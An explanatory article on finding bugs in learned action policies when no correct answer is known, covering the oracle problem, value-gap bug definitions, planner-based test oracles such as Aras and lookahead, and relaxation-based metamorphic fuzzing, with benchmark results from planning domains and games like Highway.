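# Finding bugs in learned decision policies when no correct answer is known

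## What counts as a bug when nobody knows the right action?

A policy is a function that chooses an action for each situation a system can be in. Many current policies are neural networks that learned by trial and error in a simulator, and engineers use them to play games, steer robots and vehicles, and solve planning problems. Policy testing is the search for situations in which a policy decides badly. It borrows most of its vocabulary from software testing, but no programmer wrote down what the policy should do in each situation, and usually nobody can work it out afterwards.

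For example, a delivery van is at a depot with one parcel for customer A and one for customer B. Driving from the depot to A takes 3 units of fuel, driving from the depot to B takes 7, and driving between the customers takes 5. A state is a complete description of the situation in which the policy must act. Here it consists of the van's position and the parcels still on board. The actions are the drives, and the van drops off each parcel when it reaches that parcel's customer. A run is the sequence of states and actions that follows when the policy acts from a given state. One policy drives to B first and then to A, and its run takes 7 + 5 = 12 units of fuel.

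Researchers usually write such a problem as a Markov decision process. In *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023) give it four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after the policy acts, and a reward function that assigns a number to each state-action pair. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. If roadworks stop one in ten attempts to drive between the customers, the van arrives with probability 0.9 and stays put with probability 0.1. In the plain version of the example, every drive succeeds, so it is a classical planning problem, with fuel cost in place of reward.

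### The oracle problem

A test oracle is a procedure for deciding whether a test's outputs are right. Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define it as a partial function, which accepts or rejects some of the behaviour a tester observes and may give no answer for the rest. They measure it against the "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that is always right and that nobody has outside trivial cases. A real oracle can accept bad behaviour or reject good behaviour, and in general no oracle avoids both mistakes.

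The oracle problem is the difficulty of getting a usable oracle. Elaine Weyuker argued in 1982 that in most situations testers cannot realistically have one. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) give an example similar to the delivery van, a program that returns the shortest route through a network. Anyone can check that the route exists, but checking that no other route is shorter is harder because the number of routes grows exponentially with the size of the network.

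Testers get round the problem by comparing outputs with each other. Suppose a tester with no calculator wants to check a program that adds two numbers. The tester asks it for 4,817 + 2,956 and then for 2,956 + 4,817. If the answers differ, the tester can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the sum. The rule that the answers must agree is a metamorphic relation, which *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2018) defines as a necessary property of the intended function that links two or more inputs and their outputs. The tester starts from a source input, derives a follow-up input from it, runs the program on both and checks the relation. For the route program, if the roads are two-way, the follow-up input swaps the start and destination, and the route length must stay the same.

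*Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) points out that satisfying such relations is necessary for a program to be correct but does not make it correct. For example, a program that multiplied its two numbers instead of adding them would pass every swap test. Even so, the 2018 review by Chen and colleagues reports that a single simple relation exposed more than 100 faults in GCC and LLVM, two widely used C compilers. For policies, one family of relations compares a situation with a relaxation of it, meaning the same situation made no harder, for instance by removing an obstacle.

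### Crashes that nothing could have prevented

One shortcut is to count as bugs only the failures anyone can see. Barr and colleagues describe "implicit" oracles, which need no specification because they catch obvious faults such as a program crash. For a policy, the equivalent is a failure like a car hitting something or a parcel never arriving. Much of policy testing has worked this way. Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging a Policy*, observe that earlier research on sequential decisions only looked for events in the environment that lead to a failure. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, still describe the usual test oracle as a pass-or-fail check on the run.

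Some disasters happen whatever the policy does. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) mentions traffic that leaves a car no way to avoid a collision, and a two-legged robot already too far off balance to recover. A failure in such a state is a false alarm, because it gives no information about the policy's quality. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) describes a warehouse robot that keeps failing to deliver packages. Its policy may be flawed, or a pallet may be blocking every path to the storage area, in which case retraining won't help and someone has to move the pallet.

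The shortcut also misses bad decisions that don't end in disaster. The van that uses 12 units of fuel delivers both parcels and hits nothing, so it passes a crash check, although it could have done the job with much less.

### A bug as a gap in value

Steinmetz and colleagues therefore build their definition on a comparison. A state is a bug only if some other policy would do better from there. To make this exact they need a testing objective, the measure by which a tester judges a run, and they write it as a value function. $V^{\pi}(s)$ stands for the value that policy $\pi$ achieves from state $s$, and $V^{*}(s)$ for the best value that any policy achieves from $s$. The state $s$ is a bug in $\pi$ if

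$$|V^{\pi}(s) - V^{*}(s)| > 0,$$

and the quantity on the left is the gap.

Suppose the objective is plan cost, so lower is better. From the depot, the van's policy produces a plan that costs 12. Driving to A first costs 3 + 5 = 8, and no other order is cheaper. The gap is 4, so the depot state is a bug. Once the van has reached B with A's parcel still on board, the cheapest remaining drive costs 5, and the policy takes it. The gap there is 0, so that state is not a bug, even though it is part of a wasteful run. A run that never delivers both parcels has infinite cost. If no plan exists from a state, the lowest possible cost is also infinite, so the state is not a bug.

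Coarser objectives fit the same definition. For goal-reaching, a run has value 1 if it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. For failure avoidance, a run has value 1 if it never meets a stated failure condition, such as a collision, and 0 otherwise. An avoidable failure is then a state from which the policy's run has value 0 but some other policy's run would have value 1. Steinmetz and colleagues remark that earlier research checked only whether the policy's run had value 0.

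| Situation | Testing objective | Policy's value | Best value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van delivers to B, then A | Plan cost | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Van delivers to B, then A | Reaching the goal | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Van circles the depot on open roads | Reaching the goal | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Landslides close every road out of the depot | Reaching the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Van hits a parked lorry after failing to brake | Avoiding a crash | 0 | 1 | 1 |
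| Runaway lorry hits the van, which has no room to move | Avoiding a crash | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two groups have extended the definition to cases where outcomes depend on chance, and their versions can disagree. Eniser and colleagues count a state as a bug if the policy is more likely to fail from it than some other policy would be. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, consider the worst case. They call a policy safe in a state only if no possible outcome leads to an unsafe state, and they count the state as a bug if the policy is unsafe there but another policy would be safe.

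If even the best driver has a 1% chance of a collision on a stretch of road and the policy has a 10% chance, the probabilistic definition counts this as a bug with a gap of 9 percentage points. The worst-case definition does not count it as a bug, because no policy can rule out a collision. The worst-case definition suits systems that can be made completely safe. Ordinary roads seldom allow that, so the definition would miss a lot of bad driving there.

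### Why the whole run counts

The definition applies to states. Calling a state a bug means that something goes wrong somewhere in the run that starts there, so the action that the policy takes in that state may still be good. Jain and colleagues give the example of a car that accelerates towards a wall. The states before that moment are bugs too, including the one 27 steps earlier in which the car turned a corner, even though nothing was wrong with the turn.

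Steinmetz and colleagues rejected a definition that might seem more natural, in which a state is a bug only if the action chosen there belongs to no optimal policy. Their counterexample has two crossings, $s_1$ and $s_2$, joined by a road, and each crossing also has its own road to the goal. The testing objective is reaching the goal, so detours don't matter. An optimal policy can therefore go from $s_1$ to $s_2$ and on to the goal, and another can go from $s_2$ to $s_1$ and on to the goal. A policy that drives from each crossing to the other never reaches the goal, but this definition would count neither state as a bug.

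Checking one step at a time would find nothing wrong, because the best achievable value is 1 both before and after each drive. But the run has value 0, so the gap is 1 and both crossings are bugs under the definition. The step-by-step check misses them because the loop has zero cost. If each drive cost 1 unit and the tester measured plan cost, crossing over from $s_1$ would lead to a total cost of at least 2, compared with 1 for the direct road, and the check would catch it. According to Steinmetz and colleagues, the same weakness appears when plans contain zero-cost actions and when the objective is to maximise the probability of reaching the goal.

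Judging whole runs means that one mistake can turn a long trail of states into bugs. The paper's experiments on Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks, generated about 145 test states per task on average, and 64% of them were bugs for the goal-reaching objective. Those bugs formed fewer than eight connected regions per task. The number of bug states is therefore a poor estimate of how many separate things are wrong with a policy, and finding the decision responsible takes further work.

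### If nearly everything is a bug

Nobody expects a learned policy to be optimal everywhere. A definition of "bug" that includes any shortfall from optimal behavior may flag almost every state, which seems too broad a use of the word.

If every state where the policy could have done better counts as a bug, the list may be too long to help an engineer decide what to fix. Steinmetz and colleagues tested a learned policy on Gripper, a benchmark in which a robot carries balls between rooms. The policy reached the goal from every test state they generated, but their test oracles found a shorter plan for about 90% of those states.

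One answer is to test the policy on an objective it must meet. On Gripper, the same policy shows no bugs in those test states if the objective is reaching the goal. The testing objective can differ from the training objective, and Steinmetz and colleagues argue that it often should. A learned driver trades travel time against other things, so nobody can expect it to get travel time exactly right, but preventing avoidable collisions is a "must-have". Jain and colleagues consider policies trained with rewards for reaching goals and penalties for unsafe states, but they test only safety. In their experiments, these tests often took little computation, which is not true of tests for optimal cost.

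A narrow objective misses some bugs, though. A van that never leaves the depot never hits anything on the road, so its gap for crash avoidance is zero. A tester who adopts must-have objectives probably needs at least two, one for safety and one for getting the job done.

The other answer is to keep the demanding objective and rank the bugs by gap. A bug that wastes 4 units out of 12 then ranks above one that wastes a tenth of a unit. This is sensible, but the exact gap depends on the best achievable value, which the tester usually does not know. A tester who has found a plan of cost 10 for the van knows only that the gap is at least 2, when it is actually 4. A ranking based on such lower bounds partly reflects how hard the tester searched in each case. Ranking by gap also cannot distinguish between bugs when the objective's only values are 0 and 1, since every bug then has a gap of 1. For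 safety, Jain and colleagues propose grading bugs instead by how many of the policy's decisions along a run would have to change to make it safe. They suggest that bugs needing fewer changes may take less effort to resolve.

### Confirming a bug

The definition contains $V^{*}(s)$, which brings back the oracle problem. For plan cost, an exact procedure for deciding whether a state is a bug would also decide whether the policy's plan is optimal. Steinmetz and colleagues express this as bug confirmation subsuming optimal planning. The number of possible delivery orders grows from 2 with two parcels to 3,628,800 with ten. Good planning software does not check every order, but because of this growth it still often cannot find optimal plans for large problems. People use learned policies on large problems for that reason. Eniser and colleagues likewise conclude that a test which requires knowledge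 of the optimal policies "defeats the scalability of testing".

The problem's difficulty depends a good deal on the objective. Steinmetz and colleagues found a perfect oracle completely infeasible for plan cost on most of their benchmarks, but sometimes trivial for goal-reaching. In several of the planning domains, the effects of every action can be undone, so a plan exists from every state and any failure to reach the goal is a bug. A model checker, a program that analyses a complete formal model of a system, can also provide exact answers where it can compute the optimal behaviour. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) uses this method to check language models' claims about an environment, for instance that an action is suboptimal or a state unsafe. The method stops working when the formal model has too many states to analyse.

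Elsewhere, testers make do with oracles that confirm some bugs and miss others. These oracles don't need to know the best plan, because finding any better plan proves that a state is a bug. The van's depot state, for example, is a bug as soon as anyone finds a route with a cost of 11. Proving that a state is not a bug requires ruling out every alternative, so when an oracle reports no bug, that is only weak evidence that the policy did well.

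The same asymmetry applies to judging whether a failure was avoidable. Betten and colleagues keep a test case only if at least one of several policies passes it, which proves that the task can be done. But this filter also discards possible tasks that none of their policies can do. Mehta and colleagues run a separate planner on each task. If it finds a safe plan and the tested system fails, the failure was avoidable. If it finds none, they attribute the failure to the environment. That attribution is less secure because the planner searches only to a limited depth, so it can come back without a plan either because the warehouse is blocked or because the search stopped too early.

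## How can a planner prove that the policy could have done better?

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. If it finds a better plan than the policy's, that proves the policy has a bug, so a planner can serve as a test oracle. Steinmetz and colleagues worked out this approach for classical planning, where each action has only one possible outcome in a given state and the tester has a complete model of the task.

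### Classical planning tasks

A classical planning task consists of variables, actions with costs, an initial state and a goal. In the delivery example, one variable gives the van's position (the depot, A or B), and each parcel has a variable with the values "on board" and "delivered". A state gives every variable a value, while the goal usually fixes only some of the variables. Here, both parcels must be "delivered", and the van may end up anywhere.

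Each action has a precondition, an effect and a cost. For the drive from the depot to A, the precondition is that the van is at the depot, the effect is that the van is at A and A's parcel is delivered, and the cost is 3. All other variables keep their values. This description stays short even when the number of states is very large. Twenty parcels, each either on board or delivered, allow more than a million combinations.

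A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from a given state to the goal, and its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions. Since nothing depends on chance, a policy has exactly one run from each state. The tester can find the cost of that run by executing it once, but doesn't know the lowest possible cost from that state.

### Bounds on the best cost

Planning researchers have many methods for bounding the best cost $V^{*}(s)$ without computing it. An optimistic bound $h(s)$ is never above the best cost, and a pessimistic bound $H(s)$ is never below it:

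$$h(s) \le V^{*}(s) \le H(s).$$

Suppose the van now has three customers on a different road network, and the policy's plan costs 12. Three deliveries need at least three drives. If the cheapest road costs 2, no plan can cost less than 6, so 6 is an optimistic bound. The cost of any plan is a pessimistic bound, because the best plan can't cost more. If a planner finds a plan that costs 10, the gap is at least 12 − 10 = 2, so the state is a bug.

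The optimistic bound of 6 doesn't prove that the policy, which had a cost of 12, could have done better. The best possible cost could be 7, in which case the policy wasted 5 units, or 12, in which case the policy was optimal. An optimistic bound can limit the size of the gap, and a bound of 12 would prove the policy optimal, but an optimistic bound cannot show that the policy did badly. A pessimistic bound worse than the policy's own cost doesn't help either. If the planner returns a plan with a cost of 15, the tester still doesn't know whether 12 was the best possible.

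The same holds for goal-reaching tasks, where an optimistic bound is a check that identifies some of the states from which the goal can't be reached. It can show that a failure isn't a bug, but to confirm a bug the tester needs a plan that reaches the goal.

One might hope to get more out of optimistic bounds by comparing two states. Suppose a tester modifies a state $s_0$ to obtain a new state $s$. If the policy's gap is wider at $s$, then $s$ is a bug, because the gap at $s_0$ cannot be less than 0. For example, suppose the policy's cost is 9 from $s_0$ and 12 from $s$, while the best cost is at least 7 from $s_0$ and at most 9 from $s$. The policy's cost rises by 3 and the best cost by at most 2, so the gap widens and $s$ is a bug.

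But the tester didn't need $s_0$ for this. A cost of 9 is possible from $s$ and the policy spends 12, which already proves a gap of at least 3. This is no accident of the numbers. When the tester wants low costs, the comparison confirms a bug if

$$V^{\pi}(s) - V^{\pi}(s_0) > H(s) - h(s_0),$$

and moving terms around gives

$$V^{\pi}(s) > H(s) + \left[V^{\pi}(s_0) - h(s_0)\right].$$

No policy can cost less than an optimistic bound, so the term in brackets is never negative. Therefore, $V^{\pi}(s) > H(s)$. Whenever the comparison confirms a bug, the pessimistic bound for $s$ alone would have confirmed it.

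Steinmetz and colleagues prove this for objectives that the tester wants to minimise or maximise. They conclude that confirming bugs with such bounds amounts to finding a better solution than the policy's. The theorem covers only bounds that the tester computes for each state separately. A tester who knows how two states compare, for instance from a dominance function, has additional information.

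### Four test oracles

The most direct way to get a better plan is to improve the one the policy produced. Nakhost and Müller (2010), in *Action Elimination and Plan Neighborhood Graph Search*, describe Aras, a tool that improves plans from fast planners. Steinmetz and colleagues apply it to the policy's run. If Aras returns a better plan, the state where the run started is a bug.

Aras alternates between two procedures. One of them, action elimination, goes through the plan from the start and tries removing each action in turn, along with any later actions whose preconditions no longer hold. If the shorter plan still reaches the goal, Aras keeps it. Suppose the two-parcel van drives to A, back to the depot, to A again and then to B, for a total of 3 + 3 + 3 + 5 = 14. Without the first drive, the van is still at the depot and cannot drive back from A, so Aras removes that action too. The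 two remaining drives deliver both parcels for a total of 8. Action elimination is greedy and can miss better cuts, because finding the cuts that leave the lowest total is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case.

Leaving out actions doesn't help the van that drives to B and then to A, since it needs both drives. Aras's other procedure, plan neighbourhood graph search, explores a limited number of nearby states from every state along the plan. It then joins everything it has explored into one graph and searches for the cheapest path to the goal. For the van, exploring from the depot adds the drive to A and the drive from A to B, so the graph contains the plan that costs 8. Aras doubles the exploration limit and repeats the process from the improved plan until it runs out of time or memory.

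According to Nakhost and Müller, the main limitation of Aras is that it only finds improvements near the plan it starts from. It does well on transport problems, where changing one delivery hardly affects the others, and badly on problems where improving the plan means changing it from the beginning. It also needs a complete plan to start with, so it can't improve a run that never reaches the goal.

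The lookahead oracle of Steinmetz and colleagues works on both kinds of run and needs no separate planner. It tries every sequence of actions up to a fixed depth, lets the policy take over after each one, and adds the cost of the forced actions to the cost of the rest of the run. From the depot, one forced sequence is the single drive to A. The policy then drives to B, for a total cost of 8. The original run cost 12, so it is a bug. A bug is also confirmed if the policy failed from the starting state but reaches the goal after one of the forced sequences. Lookahead suits a policy that makes an early mistake and does well otherwise. A mistake ten steps into the run is usually beyond the search depth.

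Two shortcuts are also available when actions can be reversed. For goal-reaching, every failure is then a bug, so the oracle doesn't need to search. For plan cost, the oracle uses the route by which the tester created the test state, typically a short random walk from an earlier state. If each action has an inverse of the same cost, one possible plan is to retrace that walk and follow the policy from the earlier state. Suppose the walk cost 2, and the policy's plan costs 9 from the earlier state and 14 from the test state. Retracing the walk first would cost 2 + 9 = 11, which is less than 14, so the test state is a bug.

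### Results on ASNet policies

Steinmetz and colleagues tried these oracles on policies called Action Schema Networks (ASNets). *ASNets* (Toyer, Thiébaux and colleagues, 2019) describes a neural network whose layers alternate between small modules for actions and small modules for facts about the state. The network connects an action to a fact if the fact appears in the action's precondition or effect. Actions of the same type, such as all drive actions, share learned weights, so a network for a 50-block problem can use weights learned on 8-block problems.

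The policy learns by imitating a conventional planner. During training, it runs on small problems, the planner supplies a good action for each state the policy visits, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to copy those actions. In Blocksworld, Toyer and colleagues trained on 25 problems with 8 to 10 blocks and tested on 30 problems with 35 or 50. The standard network solved all 30, and a version without extra inputs from planning heuristics and past actions solved 24. Steinmetz and colleagues tested policies of this simpler kind.

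Their benchmark covered ten planning domains. They took two policies from Toyer and colleagues and trained the other eight. Of the 415 tasks, they used only the 237 that the policy could solve from the initial state. For each task, they spent up to five hours generating at most 200 test states and allowed each oracle up to ten hours to check them. They limited lookahead to two actions because one call to a policy typically took at least 0.2 seconds and runs often had hundreds of steps.

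The table gives the percentage of test states that each oracle confirmed as bugs, averaged over the tasks in a domain. "Failed runs" are the test states from which the policy did not reach the goal, and "completed runs" are those from which it did. For failed runs, a perfect oracle can always determine whether a plan exists.

| Domain | Failed runs: lookahead | Failed runs: perfect oracle | Completed runs: lookahead | Completed runs: Aras | Completed runs: going back |
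|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 65.3 | 100 | 49.0 | 20.1 | 5.0 |
| Satellite | 88.2 | 100 | 70.5 | 37.4 | 1.0 |
| Transport | 97.8 | 100 | 37.1 | 48.6 | 1.5 |
| Storage | 88.5 | 100 | 13.9 | 23.4 | 0.4 |
| Scanalyzer | 40.7 | 100 | 12.3 | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| VisitAll | 19.8 | 100 | 12.2 | 15.4 | 2.9 |
| Gripper | no failures | no failures | 15.2 | 90.1 | 0.5 |
| Floortile | 0.7 | 4.6 | 33.7 | 49.0 | not applicable |
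| Matching Blocksworld | 0.5 | 1.1 | 8.3 | 60.0 | not applicable |

In the tenth domain, Spanner, the oracles found no bugs. Every plan in Spanner is optimal, and the policy apparently reaches the goal whenever the goal is reachable.

Matching Blocksworld has two robot grippers, and using the wrong one can make the goal permanently unreachable. According to the perfect oracle, only 1.1% of the policy's failures in this domain were avoidable from the test state, so if a tester had counted every failure as a bug, nearly all of the reports would have been false alarms.

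Every failure in the first six domains is a bug, so the lookahead figures for failed runs there measure the share of bugs the oracle catches. In Blocksworld, for example, it missed about a third of them. Steinmetz and colleagues also use "recall" for the figures for completed runs, but those are shares of the tested states. Some of those states are not bugs, and nobody knows how many without the best plans.

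An oracle that flags 37.4% of states, as Aras did in Satellite, may therefore have found nearly all the bugs or only a small part of them. Together, the three oracles for plan cost confirmed 74.9% of the completed runs in Satellite as bugs, so Aras found at most half of the bugs there. Some of the percentages are also based on very few states. In Floortile, the policy reached the goal from an average of 1.5 test states per task, or about 21 over the whole domain.

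Lookahead did best by a wide margin in Blocksworld and Satellite, while Aras did best in most other domains, probably because they search in different places. Lookahead changes the first two actions and then accepts whatever run follows, however different it is, whereas Aras stays close to the original run but can repair any part of it.

*Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) also reports results for several ordinary planners, run on the same policies for comparison with up to 30 minutes per test state. One of them was A\*, a search method that guarantees the best plan if it finishes. In Storage, A\* flagged 32.6% of the test states, and no other oracle flagged more. In Satellite, it flagged 53.0%, slightly less than the 54.5% from a combination of Aras and a fast planner, and all the oracles together flagged 58.4%. A finished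 A\* search settles whether a state is a bug, so the bugs A\* missed must be in states where it ran out of time or memory.

More recent results suggest that planner-based oracles can miss many bugs. In *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing*, Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann (2026) added rival policies and dominance functions to the combination of Aras and a fast planner. On completed runs in Miconic, an elevator-scheduling benchmark, the planner-based combination flagged 15.2% of states as bugs and the full set of methods flagged 63.2%, so the planner-based combination missed at least three quarters of the bugs. In Childsnack, another planning benchmark, the additions only raised the figure from 42.4% to 42.8%.

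### Why learn a policy if a planner can do better?

An obvious objection is that if a planner can find a better plan than the policy, an engineer could use the planner instead.

The usual answer is that the tester has more time. A policy in service has to choose its next action quickly, while a tester can leave a planner running overnight. Even shallow lookahead is too slow for many uses. If each state allows ten actions, looking two steps ahead produces about 100 end states. Running the policy for 100 steps from each of them, at 0.2 seconds per step, takes about 2,000 seconds, or just over half an hour, which is acceptable for a test but too slow for deciding which way a vehicle should turn.

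Testing also takes time only once, before the policy goes into service. *On Picking Good Policies* (Eisenhut, Fišer and colleagues, 2025) used bug tests to choose among the many versions of a policy that training produces. In the Miconic domain, choosing by the number of validation tasks solved gave policies with confirmed bugs in 66.7% of the test states. Adding bug tests to the selection reduced this to 47.5%, although it made little difference in several other domains.

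An engineer with a few hard problems and plenty of time may well be better off with a planner than a learned policy. When Toyer and colleagues included their networks' training time, which was up to two hours, conventional planners were ahead until training finished. They concluded that in most of their domains, training was worthwhile for one very large problem or a collection of moderately large ones. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025), language models wrote programs to serve as policies and others to guide search. The policies were faster on simpler problems, but search solved more of the complex ones. However, *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) reports a training method that can produce nearly perfect policies that need no search when they run.

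The objection is harder to answer when problems are too large for the planner even if it runs all night. People most want a learned policy for these problems, but the planner may be useless as an oracle for them. On five of the 50-block problems of Toyer and colleagues, the planner LAMA produced plans of 200 to 286 actions, while the networks needed only 134 to 164. A tester comparing the networks' plans with LAMA's would have found no bugs on those five problems, even if the networks' plans were not optimal.

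Plan improvement and lookahead partly avoid this difficulty because they build on the policy's own decisions. Aras starts with the policy's complete plan and only has to improve it by one unit, while lookahead leaves most decisions to the policy. Both can therefore expose mistakes on problems that no planner could solve well from scratch, but only if the mistakes are fairly simple to correct. Another option is to test on smaller problems, since policies like ASNets use the same weights at every size. Such tests can show that the weights produce bad decisions, but finding no mistakes with 20 blocks does not guarantee good behaviour with 50.

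### When the model is wrong

A better plan proves that the policy has a bug only if the plan would work in the environment where the policy acts. If the planner's model omits a road closure, its plan may use a road that the van cannot take, and the reported bug is a false alarm. The planner may also miss a real bug if its model omits a road that exists. Robots and vehicles have this problem, but planning benchmarks don't, because their formal description is the whole environment.

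Mehta and colleagues' planner does not need a written model of what each action does. It sends sequences of actions to a simulator and observes the resulting states. The tested system runs in the same simulator, so the comparison is fair, but a mistake in the simulator affects both the planner and the tested system. If the simulated floor has too much grip, the planner may find a fast route on which a real robot would slip, and the tested system may look bad for driving carefully.

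A learned model of the environment adds another source of error. *FlexiWorld* (2026) compares a system's results on PushT, a simulated control task, with and without a search for better commands inside its learned model. Over 1,200 evaluations, the search turned 183 failures into successes and 69 successes into failures. It chose commands by their predicted cost, and in those 69 cases the chosen commands did worse when carried out. A tester who used the predictions as an oracle would have counted some of the policy's good decisions as bugs.

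A tester can guard against this by running the supposedly better plan in the real environment, or in the most accurate simulator available, before reporting a bug. If outcomes are certain, one successful run is enough. If they depend on chance, a single good run may be luck, so the tester has to run both the plan and the policy many times and compare the averages. The theorem about bounds assumes that the tester knows the policy's value exactly, but repeated runs only give an estimate, so a small difference between the averages may be sampling error.

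## How can comparing two situations expose a bug?

If a planner finds a better plan than the policy's, that proves the policy decided badly. Eniser and colleagues get the same kind of proof without a planner by comparing the policy's behaviour in two states. If the policy succeeds in one state but fails in an easier one, it must have made a mistake in the easier one.

One of the games the researchers used is Highway, which they wrote themselves. The policy drives along a two-lane road and has to reach the end without hitting another car. Traffic is fast in the left lane and slow in the right. The other cars never change lane or speed, but cars may enter or leave the road at random. At each step, the policy can speed up, slow down, move left, move right or do nothing.

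Suppose the policy gets past three cars and reaches the end. The tester returns to the starting state, removes one of the three cars and runs the policy again with the same cars entering and leaving. This time the policy crashes, even though it could have got through by repeating its earlier moves, because every car it now meets was also there the first time. The crash was avoidable, so the state with two cars is a bug.

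The tester only needs to know that removing a car can't make this road harder to drive, not how to drive it well. Earlier metamorphic tests of driving systems relied on rules about the right action, such as slowing down by 25% in rain, but nobody has such rules for most tasks.

### What "easier" has to mean

The argument needs an exact definition of a relaxation, and Eniser and colleagues state theirs in terms of random seeds. A random seed is a number that fixes the chance events in a simulator, so the same policy, state and seed always give the same run. State $t$ relaxes state $s$ if, for every policy $\pi_s$, there is a policy $\pi_t$ such that, for every seed $r$,

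$$\pi_s \text{ succeeds from } s \text{ under } r \;\Longrightarrow\; \pi_t \text{ succeeds from } t \text{ under } r.$$

In Highway, $\pi_t$ can make the moves that $\pi_s$ would make if the missing car were still there. The same $\pi_t$ has to work for every seed, because a policy chosen separately for each seed could depend on which cars will enter the road later.

The proof is short. Let $P^{\pi}(s)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ fails from $s$, and let $P^{*}(s)$ be the lowest failure probability that any policy achieves there. Take a policy that achieves $P^{*}(s)$. By the definition, some policy succeeds from $t$ under every seed for which this one succeeds from $s$, so $P^{*}(t) \le P^{*}(s)$. Now suppose the tested policy $\pi$ fails more often from $t$ than from $s$. Then

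$$P^{\pi}(t) > P^{\pi}(s) \ge P^{*}(s) \ge P^{*}(t).$$

The policy therefore fails from $t$ more often than it has to, which makes $t$ a bug. For example, if it fails in 5% of runs from $s$ and 12% from $t$, some other policy fails in at most 5% of runs from $t$, so the tested policy's failure rate from $t$ is at least 7 percentage points higher than necessary.

Comparing two states helps here because the tester knows that $P^{*}(t)$ is no higher than $P^{*}(s)$, even without knowing either value. The comparison added nothing when the tester only had separate bounds for each state.

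If nothing depends on chance, the definition requires only that success be possible from $t$ whenever it is possible from $s$. Any two solvable states therefore relax each other, however different they look. Testers can't make much use of this, because the test is supposed to establish whether success is possible from $t$. In practice, they need changes that obviously keep the task solvable. Besides removing obstacles, Eniser and colleagues suggest adding fuel or postponing a deadline. They designed their relaxations by hand, but Eisenhut and colleagues later computed such relations automatically for planning tasks.

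### Bad decisions and bad luck

Estimating a failure probability takes many runs. A test can use fewer runs by fixing one seed and looking for what Eniser and colleagues call a seed-bug, where the policy fails under that seed but some other policy would have succeeded under it.

A policy can have a seed-bug even when it decided well. Suppose a driver can only choose between two lanes, and the right lane leads to a crash in 1% of runs and the left lane in 10%. A policy that chooses the right lane makes the best choice, so the state isn't a bug. But under a seed that sends another car into the right lane at the wrong moment, the policy crashes while a driver in the left lane gets through. That run is a seed-bug, although the policy could not have predicted the other car.

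A single seed can also hide a real bug. A policy that chooses the left lane has a gap of 9 percentage points, but it still gets through on 90% of seeds, so a tester who tries only one seed will probably see nothing wrong. In a game without chance events, every seed gives the same run, so the two kinds of bug are the same.

Seed-bugs are attractive because they are faster to check for than bugs. *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models* (Enişer, 2025), a dissertation that extends this work, reports that checking a Highway state took 0.4 seconds for seed-bugs and 10.1 seconds for bugs.

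### Three test oracles

Eniser and colleagues built the comparison into a testing tool called π-fuzz. It needs a simulator that the tester can set to any chosen state, but no written model of what each action does. The tool first fills a test pool, using random walks to reach new states, and then runs a test oracle on each state in the pool. They wrote three oracles:

- The bug oracle estimates how often the policy fails from the test state. It then creates a harder version of the state, for instance by adding a car, and estimates the failure rate there. If the policy fails less often from the harder version, the oracle reports the test state as a bug. Otherwise it tries another harder version, up to 500 in all.
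- The basic seed-bug oracle works only on test states from which the policy fails under the chosen seed. It runs the policy from up to 500 harder versions under the same seed and reports a seed-bug as soon as the policy succeeds from one of them.
- The extended seed-bug oracle starts from test states where the policy succeeds. It creates 500 easier versions and reports each one from which the policy fails under the same seed. These bugs are in states outside the original pool.

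All three make only one small change at a time, because a surprising result is most likely when the two states are nearly equal in difficulty. A policy that drives well among ten cars will probably also drive well on an empty road, and one that crashes among ten cars is unlikely to do better among thirty, so neither comparison is likely to reveal anything.

### Results on Highway, LunarLander and BipedalWalker

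Eniser and colleagues trained one policy for each of three games. In LunarLander, a spacecraft with a random starting velocity has to land on its legs, and the force of its engines varies at random. In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot has to cross rough ground without falling, and its actions have no random effects.

| Game | How a state becomes easier | How a state becomes harder | Policy's average reward | Best possible reward |
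|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Remove a car ahead | Add a car at a safe distance | 21 | about 30 |
| LunarLander | Lower the ground | Raise the ground, within a safe limit | 175 | 200 |
| BipedalWalker | Smooth the ground | Roughen the ground | 302 | slightly over 300 |

They ran each experiment eight times for 24 hours and estimated each failure rate from 50 runs of the policy. For comparison, they included two other oracles. One reports every failure, and the other applies a "do not change the decision" rule: if the policy succeeds from a harder state, it must take the same first action from the easier one. In Highway, they could also compute perfect oracles, which determine whether another policy would have done better. The table gives the average number of reports at the end of a Highway run.

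| Oracle | Bugs | Seed-bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 588.7 | 79.8 |
| Relaxation-based (bug oracle or basic seed-bug oracle) | 553.2 | 71.2 |
| "Do not change the decision" rule | not tested | 40.3 |

The relaxation-based oracles reported 94% as many bugs as the perfect oracle and 89% as many seed-bugs. For another version of the experiments, with 30 runs per failure rate, Enişer reports 97% and 90%. The bug counts are much higher than the seed-bug counts because the perfect and basic seed-bug oracles skip every state that the policy happens to survive under the one chosen seed.

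Eniser and colleagues counted only the rule's correct reports. By construction, the basic seed-bug oracle can find all of those too, so the rule could not have found more bugs than the oracle. The size of the gap is still informative, because the rule found only a little over half as many. It compares only the first action, so it misses any run in which the policy starts the same way and makes its mistake later.

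The basic seed-bug oracle found an average of 59.1 seed-bugs in LunarLander and 13.3 in BipedalWalker. Nobody knows how many it missed, because perfect oracles for these games required too much computation.

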